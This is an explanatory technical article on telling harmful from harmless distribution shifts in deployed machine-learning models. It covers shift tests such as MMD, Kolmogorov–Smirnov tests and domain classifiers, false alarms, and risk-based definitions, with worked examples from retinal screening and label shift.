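# Telling benign from malignant distribution shifts with shift tests and labelled performance monitoring

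## Distribution shifts and the tests that detect them

A distribution shift is a difference between the data on which developers validated a machine-learning model and the data it receives in use. Shifts are common, and happen when, for example, a hospital replaces its cameras, a disease becomes rarer, or a product finds customers in a new country. Some shifts ruin a model's accuracy, but many do not affect it. Statistical tests can detect that the data have changed, often from a few hundred unlabelled cases, but they do not show whether the model still works.

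Models already screen photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage from diabetes to the eye's blood vessels that can cause blindness. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, evaluated one that had screened more than 600,000 patients. In a random sample of 4,537 of these patients, the model caught 97.0 percent of the severe or worse cases and correctly cleared 96.4 percent of the rest. Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, built a research model of the same kind from 130,486 images collected in California. It grades each image from 0 (healthy) to 4 (the most advanced disease) and was right for 87 percent of the test images. They built it to study distribution shifts and do not consider it fit for clinics.

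Some vocabulary makes the problem precise. The source distribution, written P, is the distribution of images and correct grades on which the developers validated the model. The target distribution, Q, is the distribution of images and correct grades in the clinics that now use it. The correct grade of an image is its label. A loss ℓ puts a number on how bad a prediction is; the simplest loss is 0 for a right grade and 1 for a wrong one. The risk of a model f is its expected loss, and on the source distribution it is

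$$R_P(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\left[\ell(f(x),y)\right],$$

where x is an image and y its label. With the 0-or-1 loss the risk is just the error rate, about 0.13 for the Californian model. The risk in use, $R_Q(f)$, has the same formula with Q in place of P. It is the number that patients should care about, and nobody can compute it directly from images alone, because y is in it.

### Kinds of shift

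A joint distribution of images and labels factors in two ways. It equals p(x)p(y|x), the frequency of each image times the probability of each grade given the image. It also equals p(y)p(x|y), the frequency of each grade times the distribution of images among eyes with that grade. The common kinds of shift differ in which factor changes.

| Kind of shift | What changes | Example in eye screening |
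|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | p(x) changes, p(y\|x) stays | Clinics start to screen older patients, but any given image would still get the same grade |
| Label shift | p(y) changes, p(x\|y) stays | Better diabetes care makes severe cases rarer, but a severe case looks as it always did |
| Concept shift | p(y\|x) changes | A clinic adopts a stricter grading scale, so the same image gets a higher grade |
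| Subgroup shift | The shares of subgroups already present in the source data change | A hospital whose patients mostly belong to one ethnic group adopts the model |

Covariate shift and label shift are prominent largely because they are convenient to assume. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) point out in *Failing Loudly* that nobody can correct a model for a shift without assuming something about it, so papers on correction usually assume one of these two. Concept shift is harder to handle. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020) call a version of it annotation shift in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, and give the example of an international project whose health centres use slightly different grading scales, or whose annotators range from trainees to senior radiologists. They see no clear remedy except recalibrating the labels or grading the images again.

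These kinds of shift overlap. Suppose a blurry image is equally typical of grade 1 and grade 2, and grade 1 is nine times as common. The patient then has a 10 percent chance of having grade 2. If grade 2 becomes as common as grade 1, the chance for the same image rises to 50 percent, although neither grade looks any different. Label shift therefore usually changes p(y|x) as well. Published definitions of label shift are not always careful about this. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) defines it with p(y|x) held fixed, whereas the standard definition holds p(x|y) fixed. A subgroup shift can also be a covariate shift or a label shift, depending on how the subgroups differ, but it is distinctive in that every individual image may look normal.

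### How a two-sample test works

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of images differ by more than two random samples from a single distribution usually would. Its null hypothesis is that the distributions behind the two sets, P and Q, are equal, and its alternative is that P ≠ Q. If the target images have no labels, the test can compare only the images, so it tests the narrower hypothesis that the two distributions of x are equal.

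The test needs a statistic T, a number computed from both samples that tends to be larger when the distributions differ. It rejects the null hypothesis when T exceeds a cutoff. The significance level α, which the team fixes in advance, usually at 0.05, is the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when it is true. This error is called a false alarm or type I error. Power is the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when the distributions differ, and it depends on the shift, the statistic and the number of cases.

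To find the cutoff, most shift tests on images use a permutation test:

1. Compute T on the actual samples, say 500 source images and 500 target images.
2. Pool all 1,000 images, shuffle them, deal out 500 as mock source and 500 as mock target, and compute T again.
3. Repeat the shuffle B times.
4. Compute the p-value, p = (1 + the number of shuffles in which T was at least as large as the actual T) / (B + 1), and reject the null hypothesis if p ≤ α.

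If 12 of 999 shuffles match or exceed the actual value, p is (12 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.013, and the test rejects at the 0.05 level. One demonstration in *Bellman Contraction under MMD* (2026) used 2,000 shuffles of two samples of 70 points each.

Permutation tests rely on exchangeability. If both samples come from one distribution, the actual division of the images into "source" and "target" is as likely as any other. *Computational-Statistical Trade-off in Kernel Two-Sample Testing with Random Fourier Features* (2024) identifies the particular strength of these tests as keeping their significance level at any finite sample size, where many other methods need large samples. This guarantee fails if the images are not independent. The 130,486 retinal images came from only 31,805 patients, and photographs of the same patient resemble each other. Roschewitz and colleagues had the same problem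 with mammograms, which came four to an exam, so they shuffled whole exams instead of single images.

A p-value of 0.013 means that if there were no shift, a difference at least this large would turn up in about 1.3 percent of comparisons. It is not the probability that there was no shift. It also doesn't measure the size of the shift, since a small difference in a large sample can produce the same p-value as a large difference in a small sample.

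### The domain classifier

A domain classifier is a second model that a monitoring team trains to tell source images from target images. No classifier can do this better than chance if the two distributions of images are equal, so if the domain classifier does, the distributions differ.

Lopez-Paz and Oquab's *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) sets out the procedure. Tag each source image 0 and each target image 1. Shuffle the tagged images and split them into a training part and a held-out part. Train a binary classifier on the training part. Then compute its accuracy on the held-out part,

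$$\hat t=\frac{\text{held-out images whose tag the classifier predicts correctly}}{n_{\text{held-out}}},$$

and test whether that accuracy is higher than chance would allow. With equally many source and target images, the number of correct predictions under the null hypothesis follows a binomial distribution with probability one half. Out of 200 held-out images a useless classifier gets about 100 right. If the classifier gets 120 right, the two-sided p-value is about 0.006.

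The classifier must be tested on held-out images, because a large neural network can memorise its training images and separate any two sets of them perfectly, even two halves of the same set. Koch and colleagues used a finer statistic than accuracy, which Cheng and Cloninger had proposed earlier. It compares the classifier's average raw score on held-out source images with its average on held-out target images, so it takes into account how confident the predictions are. A permutation test sets the cutoff.

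Training a domain classifier uses part of the target sample, which leaves less for the test, and each new batch of data requires a new classifier. Roschewitz and colleagues left domain classifiers out of their comparison for that reason. But the classifier also ranks the target images by how strongly it marks them as new, which is often a good hint about what has changed.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

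Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, dispenses with the classifier and works from similarities between pairs of images. Formally it is the largest gap between the two distributions in the average of any function h from a chosen set 𝓕 of smooth functions:

$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q)=\sup_{h\in\mathcal{F}}\left(\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}[h(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim Q}[h(x')]\right).$$

Nobody has to search through the functions one by one. For the usual choice of 𝓕, a kernel k, which is a measure of similarity between two points, does the work. Rabanser and colleagues used $k(x,x')=\exp(-\lVert x-x'\rVert^2/\sigma)$, with σ set to the median distance between points in the pooled sample. It equals 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart. With n source points $x_i$ and m target points $x'_i$, the estimate of the squared discrepancy is

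$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}^2=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}k(x_i,x_j)+\frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}k(x'_i,x'_j)-\frac{2}{nm}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,x'_j).$$

The estimate is the average similarity within the source sample plus the average similarity within the target sample, minus twice the average similarity between the two samples. If these averages are 0.60, 0.62 and 0.55, the estimate is 0.60 + 0.62 − 1.10 = 0.12. If the distributions are equal, images are on average about as similar to images from the other sample as to images from their own, so the estimate is close to zero. A permutation test then checks whether 0.12 is unusually large for equal distributions.

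For a broad class of kernels, called characteristic, the true MMD is zero only if the distributions are equal. With samples of a few hundred cases, however, a poorly chosen kernel can leave the test with almost no power to detect a difference. Distances between raw pixels are a poor guide to what an image shows, so practitioners usually compress each image to a short list of numbers first. Koch and colleagues trained a neural network to supply the kernel. Computation also limits the test, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the sample size. Koch and colleagues had to shrink their images from 512 to 96 pixels a side to run it.

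### Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on the model's own outputs

The cheapest of the common shift tests reuses the monitored model. For each image the retinal model produces five probabilities, one per grade, that add up to 1 (its softmax outputs). A team collects these for source images and for target images and compares them one grade at a time. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic for grade c is the largest vertical gap between two cumulative curves:

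$$D_c=\sup_z\left|F_{P,c}(z)-F_{Q,c}(z)\right|,$$

where $F_{P,c}(z)$ is the share of source images to which the model gives grade c a probability of at most z, and $F_{Q,c}(z)$ is the same share among target images. If 70 percent of source images but only 55 percent of target images have a "grade 0" probability below 0.9, then $D_0$ is at least 0.15.

Testing each of the five grades separately gives five chances of a false alarm. If the tests were independent and each ran at the 0.05 level, at least one would reject in about 23 percent of cases without any shift. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, so the procedure signals a shift only if at least one p-value is 0.05/5 = 0.01 or lower. This keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 0.05 or less no matter how the tests depend on each other, but it reduces the power to detect real shifts.

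Why should a model's outputs reveal that its inputs have changed? For label shift there is an argument, which Rabanser and colleagues take from earlier work by Lipton, Wang and Smola. If eyes of each grade look as they did before, the frequency with which the model predicts grade i in the target data is

$$Q(\hat y=i)=\sum_j P(\hat y=i\mid y=j)\,Q(y=j).$$

The conditional probabilities on the right form the model's confusion matrix. If that matrix is invertible, different mixes of true grades always produce different mixes of predictions, so any label shift changes the distribution of outputs. Other shifts can change the images without changing that distribution, because many different images lead to the same output.

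### How much the tests detect

*Failing Loudly*, whose conference version appeared in 2019, put these tests side by side and set the pattern for most later comparisons. Rabanser and colleagues worked with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, small colour photographs of ten kinds of object. They left the source data alone and altered the test images on purpose: they added noise, rotated, moved and zoomed images, removed images of one class, applied adversarial changes (tiny alterations computed to fool a classifier), and combined some of these. Most changes came in several strengths and affected 10, 50 or 100 percent of the images. Each test ran at the 0.05 level on samples of 10 to 10,000 target images, over five random splits of the data. The share of all simulated shifts that each test detected rose with the sample:

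| Test | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS tests on softmax outputs | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| KS tests on raw pixels | 0.03 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Domain classifier | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| MMD on features from an untrained network | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.61 | not run |

Researchers were a little surprised that the softmax outputs worked so well, since the theory behind them covers only label shift and most of these shifts were of other kinds. The domain classifier was nearly useless on small samples, as expected, because with ten images it has to learn the difference from only half of them.

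These figures are averages over shifts that the researchers chose, and detection rates varied widely between shifts. Tests on softmax outputs detected faint noise in only 10 percent of trials with 10,000 images, but they detected a sample of a single class, with some images also rotated or moved, in every trial with 20 or more images. So 0.79 is not the chance of detecting the next shift in a clinic. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (Pullu, Arslan and colleagues, 2026) repeated part of the experiment and came within 0.03 to 0.05 of the published rates on average. It covered MMD and KS tests on raw and randomly projected pixels, but not the tests on softmax outputs, which had performed best.

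Studies of medical images have since complicated the ranking. On retinal photographs, Koch and colleagues found the domain classifier the most sensitive test overall, given enough images to train on. Roschewitz and colleagues compared output tests with MMD on image features, using chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal images, and found that each kind of test misses some shifts that the other detects. When the frequency of disease changed, output tests did clearly better; feature tests caught fewer than half of these shifts on average, even with 1,000 test images. When the share of women among chest X-ray patients changed, output tests caught fewer than 5 percent of the shifts, because a pneumonia model's outputs depend little on a patient's sex. Feature tests caught 85 percent with 250 images and all of them with 1,000, provided that the features came from a network trained without task labels.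 With 1,000 images, running both kinds of test with a joint Bonferroni correction detected nearly every type of shift more than 80 percent of the time. In data without a shift, most of the tests gave false alarms about 5 percent of the time, which is the intended rate.

Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, ran detectors from open-source libraries on aerial photographs, in small windows of 16, 32 or 64 images. Detection generally improved with larger windows. The Cramér–von Mises test, a relative of the KS test, already had high detection rates at 16 images, while a detector based on the Hellinger distance needed far more. The ranking of the detectors also changed with the model that supplied the features and with the target data, so a detector that won someone else's benchmark may not work best on a team's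 own data.

### False alarms in daily monitoring

Benchmarks of this kind reward detection, but on most days a deployed monitor has no shift to detect. In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) measured how often five popular detectors raise an alarm on such days, using census records with 14 features per person. Singh simulated 30 days of monitoring, drew each day's batch from the reference data so that there was no shift, and counted the days with an alarm, averaging over five runs.

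The population stability index, which is popular in credit scoring, raised the most false alarms. It sorts a feature into bins, compares the share of cases in each bin with the reference, and raises an alarm when the total discrepancy passes a fixed threshold, here 0.2. With batches of 50 records it raised an alarm on all 30 days, with 100 records on 29, with 150 on about 12, and with 200 on 1.6. With 300 or more it raised none. The threshold doesn't adjust for sample size, and 50 records in ten bins average only five per bin, so chance alone can change the shares considerably. A domain classifier, also with a fixed threshold, raised alarms on 3 days with 50 records and 0.4 days with 200. KS tests, MMD and a related kernel method called LSDD, all of which compute p-values, raised alarms on fewer than one day in 30 at every batch size.

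A detector that rarely gives an alarm can miss real shifts. Singh also raised the ages in the data by 5 to 20 years, phased in over ten days. KS tests gave an alarm on 30 percent of the shifted days for the smallest change and on 90 percent for the largest. MMD with its default kernel gave no alarm on any of the shifted days, evidently because the 13 unchanged columns masked the change in age.

Singh writes that a Bonferroni correction cut false alarms substantially with some loss of sensitivity, but the study's tables list exactly the same false-alarm counts with and without it. A single test at the 0.05 level should raise about 1.5 false alarms in 30 days. MMD averaged about 0.2, as expected at the study's corrected threshold of 0.007, so perhaps both versions ran at that threshold. Either way, the results cannot show how the correction affects false alarms or sensitivity. The finding about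 fixed thresholds and small batches is unaffected.

### What a rejection leaves open

Suppose the retinal clinic's shift test correctly rejects. The team then knows that P and Q differ, but not whether the difference is large. For two samples of n cases each, the KS test at the 0.05 level rejects when the gap between the cumulative curves exceeds roughly $1.36\sqrt{2/n}$. That is 0.27 for 50 cases, 0.019 for 10,000 and 0.0019 for a million. No two real populations agree to within a fifth of a percentage point on everything, so a clinic that sees enough patients will eventually get a rejection, whatever happens to those patients. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) shows the effect on text, using the KS test to compare language models' uncertainty on two classes of generated words across 80 pairings of model and dataset. Half of the gaps were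 0.1 or smaller, and for most pairings the rejection rate climbed steadily as the sample grew from 50 to 10,000 word pieces, even though the gaps themselves stayed the same.

One response is to stop testing for exact equality and set the threshold so that small natural differences pass. *USAD* (2026), a paper on detecting adversarial images, tried this with CIFAR-10.1, a separate set of clean photographs that the paper treats as a benign shift from CIFAR-10. With a threshold at which only 1 percent of the benign batches raised an alarm, its two statistics detected 99.57 and 99.93 percent of the adversarial batches. This works when the harmful shift produces a larger value of the statistic than the benign one. But because the statistic measures distance between inputs rather than harm, a harmless shift can produce a larger value than a very harmful one.

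Concept shift is the extreme case, because the distance between the old and new input distributions is zero. Suppose the clinic moves to a stricter grading scale and a tenth of all images now belong one grade higher, while the patients and photographs stay the same. If the model used to grade all those images correctly, its error rate rises from 13 to 23 percent. But the distribution of x has not changed, and neither has the distribution of f(x), which depends only on x. A shift test on either will therefore reject no more often than its false-alarm rate, even with more data or a better kernel.

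Pullu and colleagues encountered this limit on 20 artificial data streams designed so that the relation between inputs and label changes but the distribution of the inputs does not. Tests on single input columns detected nothing in four of the five families of streams, and succeeded in the fifth only because of a quirk in how the generator encoded the data. MMD and tests on projections, which used inputs and true labels together, detected the change in all five. Pullu and colleagues suggest that the model's prediction can replace the label in deployment. For concept shift, this would remove the advantage, because x determines f(x), so the distribution of the pair (x, f(x)) can change only if the distribution of x does.

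Unwelcome alarms are of two kinds, which need different remedies. A false alarm occurs when there is no shift. A test at the 0.05 level that runs every day for a year will produce about 18 of them on average, and a stricter level or a correction for repeated testing reduces that number. The other kind is a correct alarm about a shift that does not matter. Rabanser and colleagues found one in the original division of MNIST into training and test digits, which everybody had assumed was random. The training sixes lean slightly to the right and the test sixes do not, and a KS test on them gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰. The shift was real but harmless, judging by the classifier's score on labelled examples of the most unusual digits. A stricter significance level would not have suppressed that alarm, and a larger sample would only have made it more certain.

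Koch and colleagues accept this limit for medical devices. They write that, under European rules, the manufacturer should respond to an alarm by looking for the cause and considering whether the shift could lower performance, and should correct the device only if necessary. Measuring any loss of performance in the retinal model requires images from the new clinics and an expert to grade them.

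## What makes a shift benign or malignant

Before an expert grades images from the new clinics, the manufacturer has to decide how poor a result would make the shift malignant. Researchers do not agree on this even for well-known shifts. *USAD* treated the photographs of CIFAR-10.1 as a benign shift from CIFAR-10. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, use the same photographs as an example of a harmful shift, because their classifier labelled 87 percent of the original test images correctly but only 77 percent of the new ones. Both descriptions are defensible, because *USAD* was about detecting tampering, and nobody had tampered with CIFAR-10.1, whereas Ginsberg and colleagues cared about accuracy.

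### From a rule of thumb to a definition

In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser and colleagues called a shift malignant if it damages predictive performance and benign if it barely affects it. They drew no exact line between the two but proposed a check. Someone labels the target images that the domain classifier most confidently marks as new, then compares the model's accuracy on them with a threshold that the user sets. The check needs few labels, but it measures accuracy only on the most unusual images. If 5 percent of images are unusual and the retinal model is right about 47 percent of those, its accuracy over all images falls only from 87 to 85 percent.

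Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, replaced the rule of thumb with an inequality. The user picks a loss, which fixes the risk, and a tolerance ε ≥ 0. A shift from P to Q is malignant for the model f if

$$R_Q(f)>R_P(f)+\varepsilon,$$

and benign otherwise, which includes shifts that make the model better. The inequality does not mention the kind of shift, and they left it out on purpose. They argue that alarms should depend on whether a shift does harm and not on whether it is a covariate shift or a label shift, partly because real shifts are often neither. During an epidemic a disease becomes more common, and its symptoms may also change as the pathogen mutates or people receive partly effective vaccines.

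They also want to spare users the delays and expense that alarms about benign shifts cause. Lin and Lee (2025), in *Monitor and Recover*, add that overcautious medical monitors have caused alarm fatigue, which endangers patients. They recommend that engineers of systems such as self-driving cars monitor the safety property instead of the distribution.

Later papers have kept the inequality and varied its parts. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) use it almost unchanged in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) allow the mean to be replaced by any number that summarises the distribution of errors, such as a quantile. This choice can change whether a shift counts as malignant. For example, if the largest tenth of a model's errors double and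 the rest stay the same, the mean error rises but the median doesn't change.

Some rival definitions measure something other than loss. Kamulete (2022), in *Test for non-negligible adverse shifts*, also tests whether the new sample is substantively worse than the old one rather than whether the two are equal, but he measures "worse" by outlier scores, which reflect how unusual a case looks. An unusual image can still be easy to grade. Ginsberg and colleagues call a covariate shift harmful if there are two or more models that all do well on P but disagree with each other more often on Q. They use disagreement because there are usually no labels in deployment, so nobody can compute the loss. But the deployed model might be right in every case where the others disagree with it. As they acknowledge, allowing a more flexible family of models also makes more shifts count as harmful. Their definition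 describes when a team loses its grounds for trusting a model, which can happen well before the model gets worse.

*What Changed?* (2026) classifies shifts by cause as real if p(y|x) changed, virtual if only p(x) changed, and incomparable if the old and new inputs barely overlap. It recommends retraining only for real shifts. This classification helps in choosing a repair, but a real shift can leave a model more accurate than before, as the worked example below shows.

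### Four choices behind every verdict

Under the risk-based definition, "this shift is benign" is an incomplete sentence until somebody has made four choices.

| Choice | One answer for the retinal model | An answer that might reverse the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Performance measure | Error rate over all five grades | Share of severe cases missed |
| Reference | The source error rate, 0.13 | A fixed requirement: at most 0.20 |
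| Tolerance above the source risk | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Population and period | All patients this month | Patients over 70, or all patients since launch |

The choice of reference causes the most confusion. With a tolerance of 0.05 above its source error rate, the retinal model may make errors on up to 18 percent of images. If its error rate in use is 19 percent, the shift is malignant by that standard but benign under a requirement of at most 20 percent. Conversely, a model with a source error rate of 17 percent could reach 21 percent without exceeding the tolerance, but it would fail the requirement. Podkopaev and Ramdas allow both standards, and mention that a warning could be issued when accuracy drops 5 percent below the training accuracy or when it drops below 80 percent.

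A requirement is the better standard when someone can work out what patients need, because patients are affected by the error rate itself, not by how much it has changed. A tolerance suits a team that cannot name a minimum but was satisfied with the model it validated. Zhang and colleagues make this assumption explicit by taking P to represent conditions in which the model performs satisfactorily. A tolerance can also miss a gradual decline. If the team takes a new reference after each yearly review, the error rate can rise from 13 to 17 to 21 percent without any single increase exceeding 0.05.

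Podkopaev and Ramdas also describe a relative tolerance, under which a shift is malignant if $R_Q(f)>(1+\varepsilon)R_P(f)$. With ε = 0.05, the limit for the retinal model is about 13.7 percent, compared with 18 percent under the absolute tolerance. A relative tolerance is often more sensible when errors are rare, because an absolute tolerance of 0.05 would let a 1 percent error rate rise to 6 percent.

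Population and period need care as well. Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025), in *Suitability Filter*, call a classifier suitable if its accuracy on one particular user's data set is at most a margin m below its accuracy on the test set. That is a statement about those cases, and next month's cases may differ. For data that keep changing, Podkopaev and Ramdas use the running risk, the average of the expected losses of all cases so far:

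$$R^{(t)}(f)=\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\mathbb{E}\left[\ell(f(x_i),y_i)\right].$$

Averaging prevents one bad day from turning a shift malignant. It also lets a long good record hide a recent decline.

### From a rejection to a model in trouble

With the definition in hand, the tempting inference "the shift test rejected, so the model is in trouble" turns out to need five premises:

1. The distributions really differ, and the rejection is not a false alarm.
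2. The difference is large enough to matter, and not just detectable in a large sample.
3. The difference affects the model's losses. If a clinic starts to send mostly left eyes, the photographs change a lot, but a model that grades both eyes equally well makes no more mistakes.
4. The losses rise on balance. The new cases may be easier than the old ones.
5. The rise takes the chosen measure past its requirement or tolerance.

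A rejection supports only the claim that the distributions differ. A distance measure can help judge whether the difference is large. The remaining premises depend on losses, about which a test on unlabelled inputs provides no information.

The same shift in recorded inputs can come with different labels, depending on its cause. In an example from *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026), a music-streaming service predicts which subscribers will leave, and their recorded listening drops. People may be listening less, which makes them more likely to leave, or a faulty link between two database tables may have written zeros for people who listen as much as ever. The size of a shift does not indicate its harm either. Leest and colleagues note that losing a whole group of columns might hardly matter, while slightly outdated values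 in another column might do serious damage. Engineers nonetheless use drift metrics as substitutes for performance, although the two are only weakly correlated. *PromptShift-CRC* (2026), a study of error guarantees for language models, even reports the opposite of the expected relationship, with larger jumps in drift accompanying fewer violations in all three families of real data.

### Where a change in risk comes from

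The change in risk has an exact formula. Write p(x, y) and q(x, y) for the densities of P and Q. Then

$$R_Q(f)-R_P(f)=\int \ell(f(x),y)\,\bigl(q(x,y)-p(x,y)\bigr)\,dx\,dy.$$

Each kind of case changes the risk by its loss multiplied by the change in its frequency. Frequencies add up to 1, so the total frequency gained by some kinds of case equals the total lost by others. If the cases that gain frequency have the same average loss as those that lose it, the risk stays the same, however many cases are involved.

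It helps to separate changes in the inputs from changes in their labels. Let $r_P(x)$ be the average loss on input x when labels follow P, and $r_Q(x)$ the same when they follow Q. Then

$$R_Q(f)-R_P(f)=\int r_P(x)\bigl(q(x)-p(x)\bigr)dx+\int \bigl(r_Q(x)-r_P(x)\bigr)q(x)\,dx.$$

A shift can raise the risk only by making at least one of the two integrals positive. The first is positive if Q has more of the inputs that were already hard for the model. The second is positive if the model's answers to the inputs in Q fit the new labels less well than they would have fitted the old ones.

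There is a catch, because $r_P(x)$ has no meaning for an input that never occurs under P. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, get around this with a third distribution, S, which gives most weight to inputs that are common under both P and Q. They compare old and new labels only on S, and this splits the change in risk into three terms:

$$\bigl(\mathbb{E}_S[r_P]-\mathbb{E}_P[r_P]\bigr)+\mathbb{E}_S[r_Q-r_P]+\bigl(\mathbb{E}_Q[r_Q]-\mathbb{E}_S[r_Q]\bigr).$$

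Their example is a model that predicts from census data whether a person has a job. It was right for 70 percent of people in West Virginia, where they trained it, and for 61 percent in Maryland. The first term is large if Maryland has more of the kinds of people the model already often misclassified in West Virginia. The second is large if similar people have different chances of having a job in the two states. The third is large if the model does badly on kinds of people who are common in Maryland but rare in West Virginia.

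Gains and losses in performance can cancel out. In the streaming example, Leest and colleagues simulated a real drop in listening, which changed the model's F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) by 0.12 on average. A simulated database fault changed it by 0.09. Both together changed it by only 0.06, presumably because they pushed the score in opposite directions.

#### How much harm a shift can do

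The formula also gives a limit on the harm. The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities that they assign to any event A:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\sup_A |P(A)-Q(A)|.$$

It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same case. If the loss always lies between 0 and 1, then

$$|R_Q(f)-R_P(f)|\le \mathrm{TV}(P,Q).$$

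*Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) gives a short proof of this standard result. The total probability that moves from some cases to others is TV(P, Q). In the worst case, all of it moves from cases with loss 0 to cases with loss 1, and the risk rises by TV(P, Q). For a loss between 0 and B, the limit is B times TV(P, Q). An unbounded loss, such as the logarithmic loss, has no such limit, because a tiny share of confidently wrong predictions can raise the average by any amount.

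So if the joint distributions of images and labels are within 0.02 of each other, the error rate cannot rise by more than two percentage points. The distance between the distributions of images alone does not give this guarantee. In the earlier example of a stricter grading scale, that distance was zero, but a tenth of the images changed grade. If each image has one correct grade, the distance between the joint distributions was 0.1, and the error rate rose by exactly that much. A small distance between inputs is therefore reassuring only if one can also assume that the labels have kept their meaning.

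A large distance between the training data and new data doesn't necessarily mean that a model will perform worse. Ginsberg and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits rotated by 0, 20, 40, 60 or 80 degrees. Its accuracy was almost the same at every angle they tested from −5 to 85 degrees, although the training set didn't include most of those angles.

### A label shift, worked through

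Podkopaev and Ramdas built an artificial example in which every quantity can be computed. Each case has two coordinates and belongs to class 0 or class 1. Each class forms a round Gaussian cloud with variance 1 in each direction. Class 0 is centred at −1 on the first axis and class 1 at +1, so the clouds overlap considerably. The second axis does not help distinguish the classes. In the source distribution, a quarter of the cases belong to class 1.

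The most accurate classifier for this source predicts class 1 when the first coordinate is greater than ½ log(0.75/0.25), or about 0.549. It therefore misses a class 1 case with probability Φ(0.549 − 1) ≈ 0.326, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. It misclassifies a class 0 case with probability 1 − Φ(0.549 + 1) ≈ 0.061. Under label shift the clouds stay where they are and only the share π of class 1 changes, so the error rate is a straight line:

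$$R(\pi)=0.061(1-\pi)+0.326\,\pi\approx 0.061+0.265\,\pi.$$

The error rate is 0.127 at π = 0.25. With a tolerance of 0.05, the shift becomes malignant when the error rate exceeds 0.177, which happens when π exceeds 0.25 + 0.05/0.265, or about 0.44.

| Share of class 1 | Error rate of the old classifier | Lowest error rate possible | Verdict at tolerance 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.087 | 0.070 | Benign |
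| 0.25 | 0.127 | 0.127 | No shift |
| 0.44 | 0.177 | 0.157 | On the boundary |
| 0.75 | 0.260 | 0.127 | Malignant |
| 0.90 | 0.300 | 0.070 | Malignant |

When class 1 becomes rarer, the old classifier's error rate falls, because it handles class 0 well. The shift is still real, since p(y|x) has changed, as it does in most label shifts. Retraining would lower the error rate a little further, from 0.087 to 0.070, so the old model is not necessarily the best available after a benign shift. When class 1's share is 0.75, the problem is no harder than it was originally, because the two classes have swapped frequencies. The old classifier's error rate doubles only because its cutoff is now in the wrong place.

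In a contrasting example, presented as benign, the centres are at −2 and +2, and the share of class 1 drops from 0.7 to 0.3. The same calculation gives an error rate of about 0.021 before the shift and 0.030 after it. Even if class 1 vanished, the error rate would only reach 0.037. At a tolerance of 0.05, no label shift could therefore be malignant for this classifier.

The benign shift is also much easier to detect. The total variation distance between the old and new inputs is 0.38 in the well-separated example, but only 0.13 in the overlapping example at the point where the shift turns malignant. Someone who used this distance to decide which shift to investigate first would therefore choose the benign one.

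The overlapping classes also show what averaging over time does. In one simulation Podkopaev and Ramdas started with a share of 0.25 and raised it by 0.1 after every 200 cases. The error rate for new cases passes 0.177 at case 401, when the share becomes 0.45. The running risk does not pass it until about case 945, by which time the classifier is wrong about 23 percent of new cases. Both dates are correct answers, one for current performance and the other for performance since launch. (A later section covers the test that detects such a rise from labelled cases.)

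### Hard cases for the definition

Suppose the retinal model's accuracy falls from 87 to 82 percent, and the clinic requires 80 percent. The shift is benign by definition, which means only that performance is still at a level the users agreed to accept. The model now gives 50 more wrong grades per 1,000 images, and some of the patients affected may be worse off. Monitoring can't determine whether the users were right to accept the requirement.

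Accuracy can also stay the same while a model's probabilities become misleading. Suppose the model reports 95 percent confidence on half of the images and 75 percent on the other half. In the source data, both figures match its accuracy, so it is 85 percent accurate overall. After a shift, it classifies 85 percent of the images in each half correctly. Overall accuracy is unchanged, so the shift is benign by that measure. But if the clinic sends only the less confident half to a doctor, the error rate among the images no doctor sees has tripled, from 5 to 15 percent.

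Podkopaev and Ramdas discuss a loss that reacts to this, the top-label Brier score. It is the squared difference between the model's confidence in its answer and 1 if the answer is right, or 0 if it is wrong. Its average has three parts:

$$\text{calibration error}-\text{sharpness}+\text{variance of the 0-or-1 loss}.$$

Calibration error is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, and sharpness measures how well the model's outputs separate likely successes from likely failures. In the example, the average Brier score rises from 0 − 0.01 + 0.1275 = 0.1175 to 0.01 − 0 + 0.1275 = 0.1375, an increase of only 0.02. A tolerance of 0.05, taken from error rates, would not flag this increase, but a relative tolerance of 10 percent would. A team therefore has to choose the tolerance for the particular loss, and a clinic that relies on the 95 percent figure should probably set a requirement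 specifically for those images.

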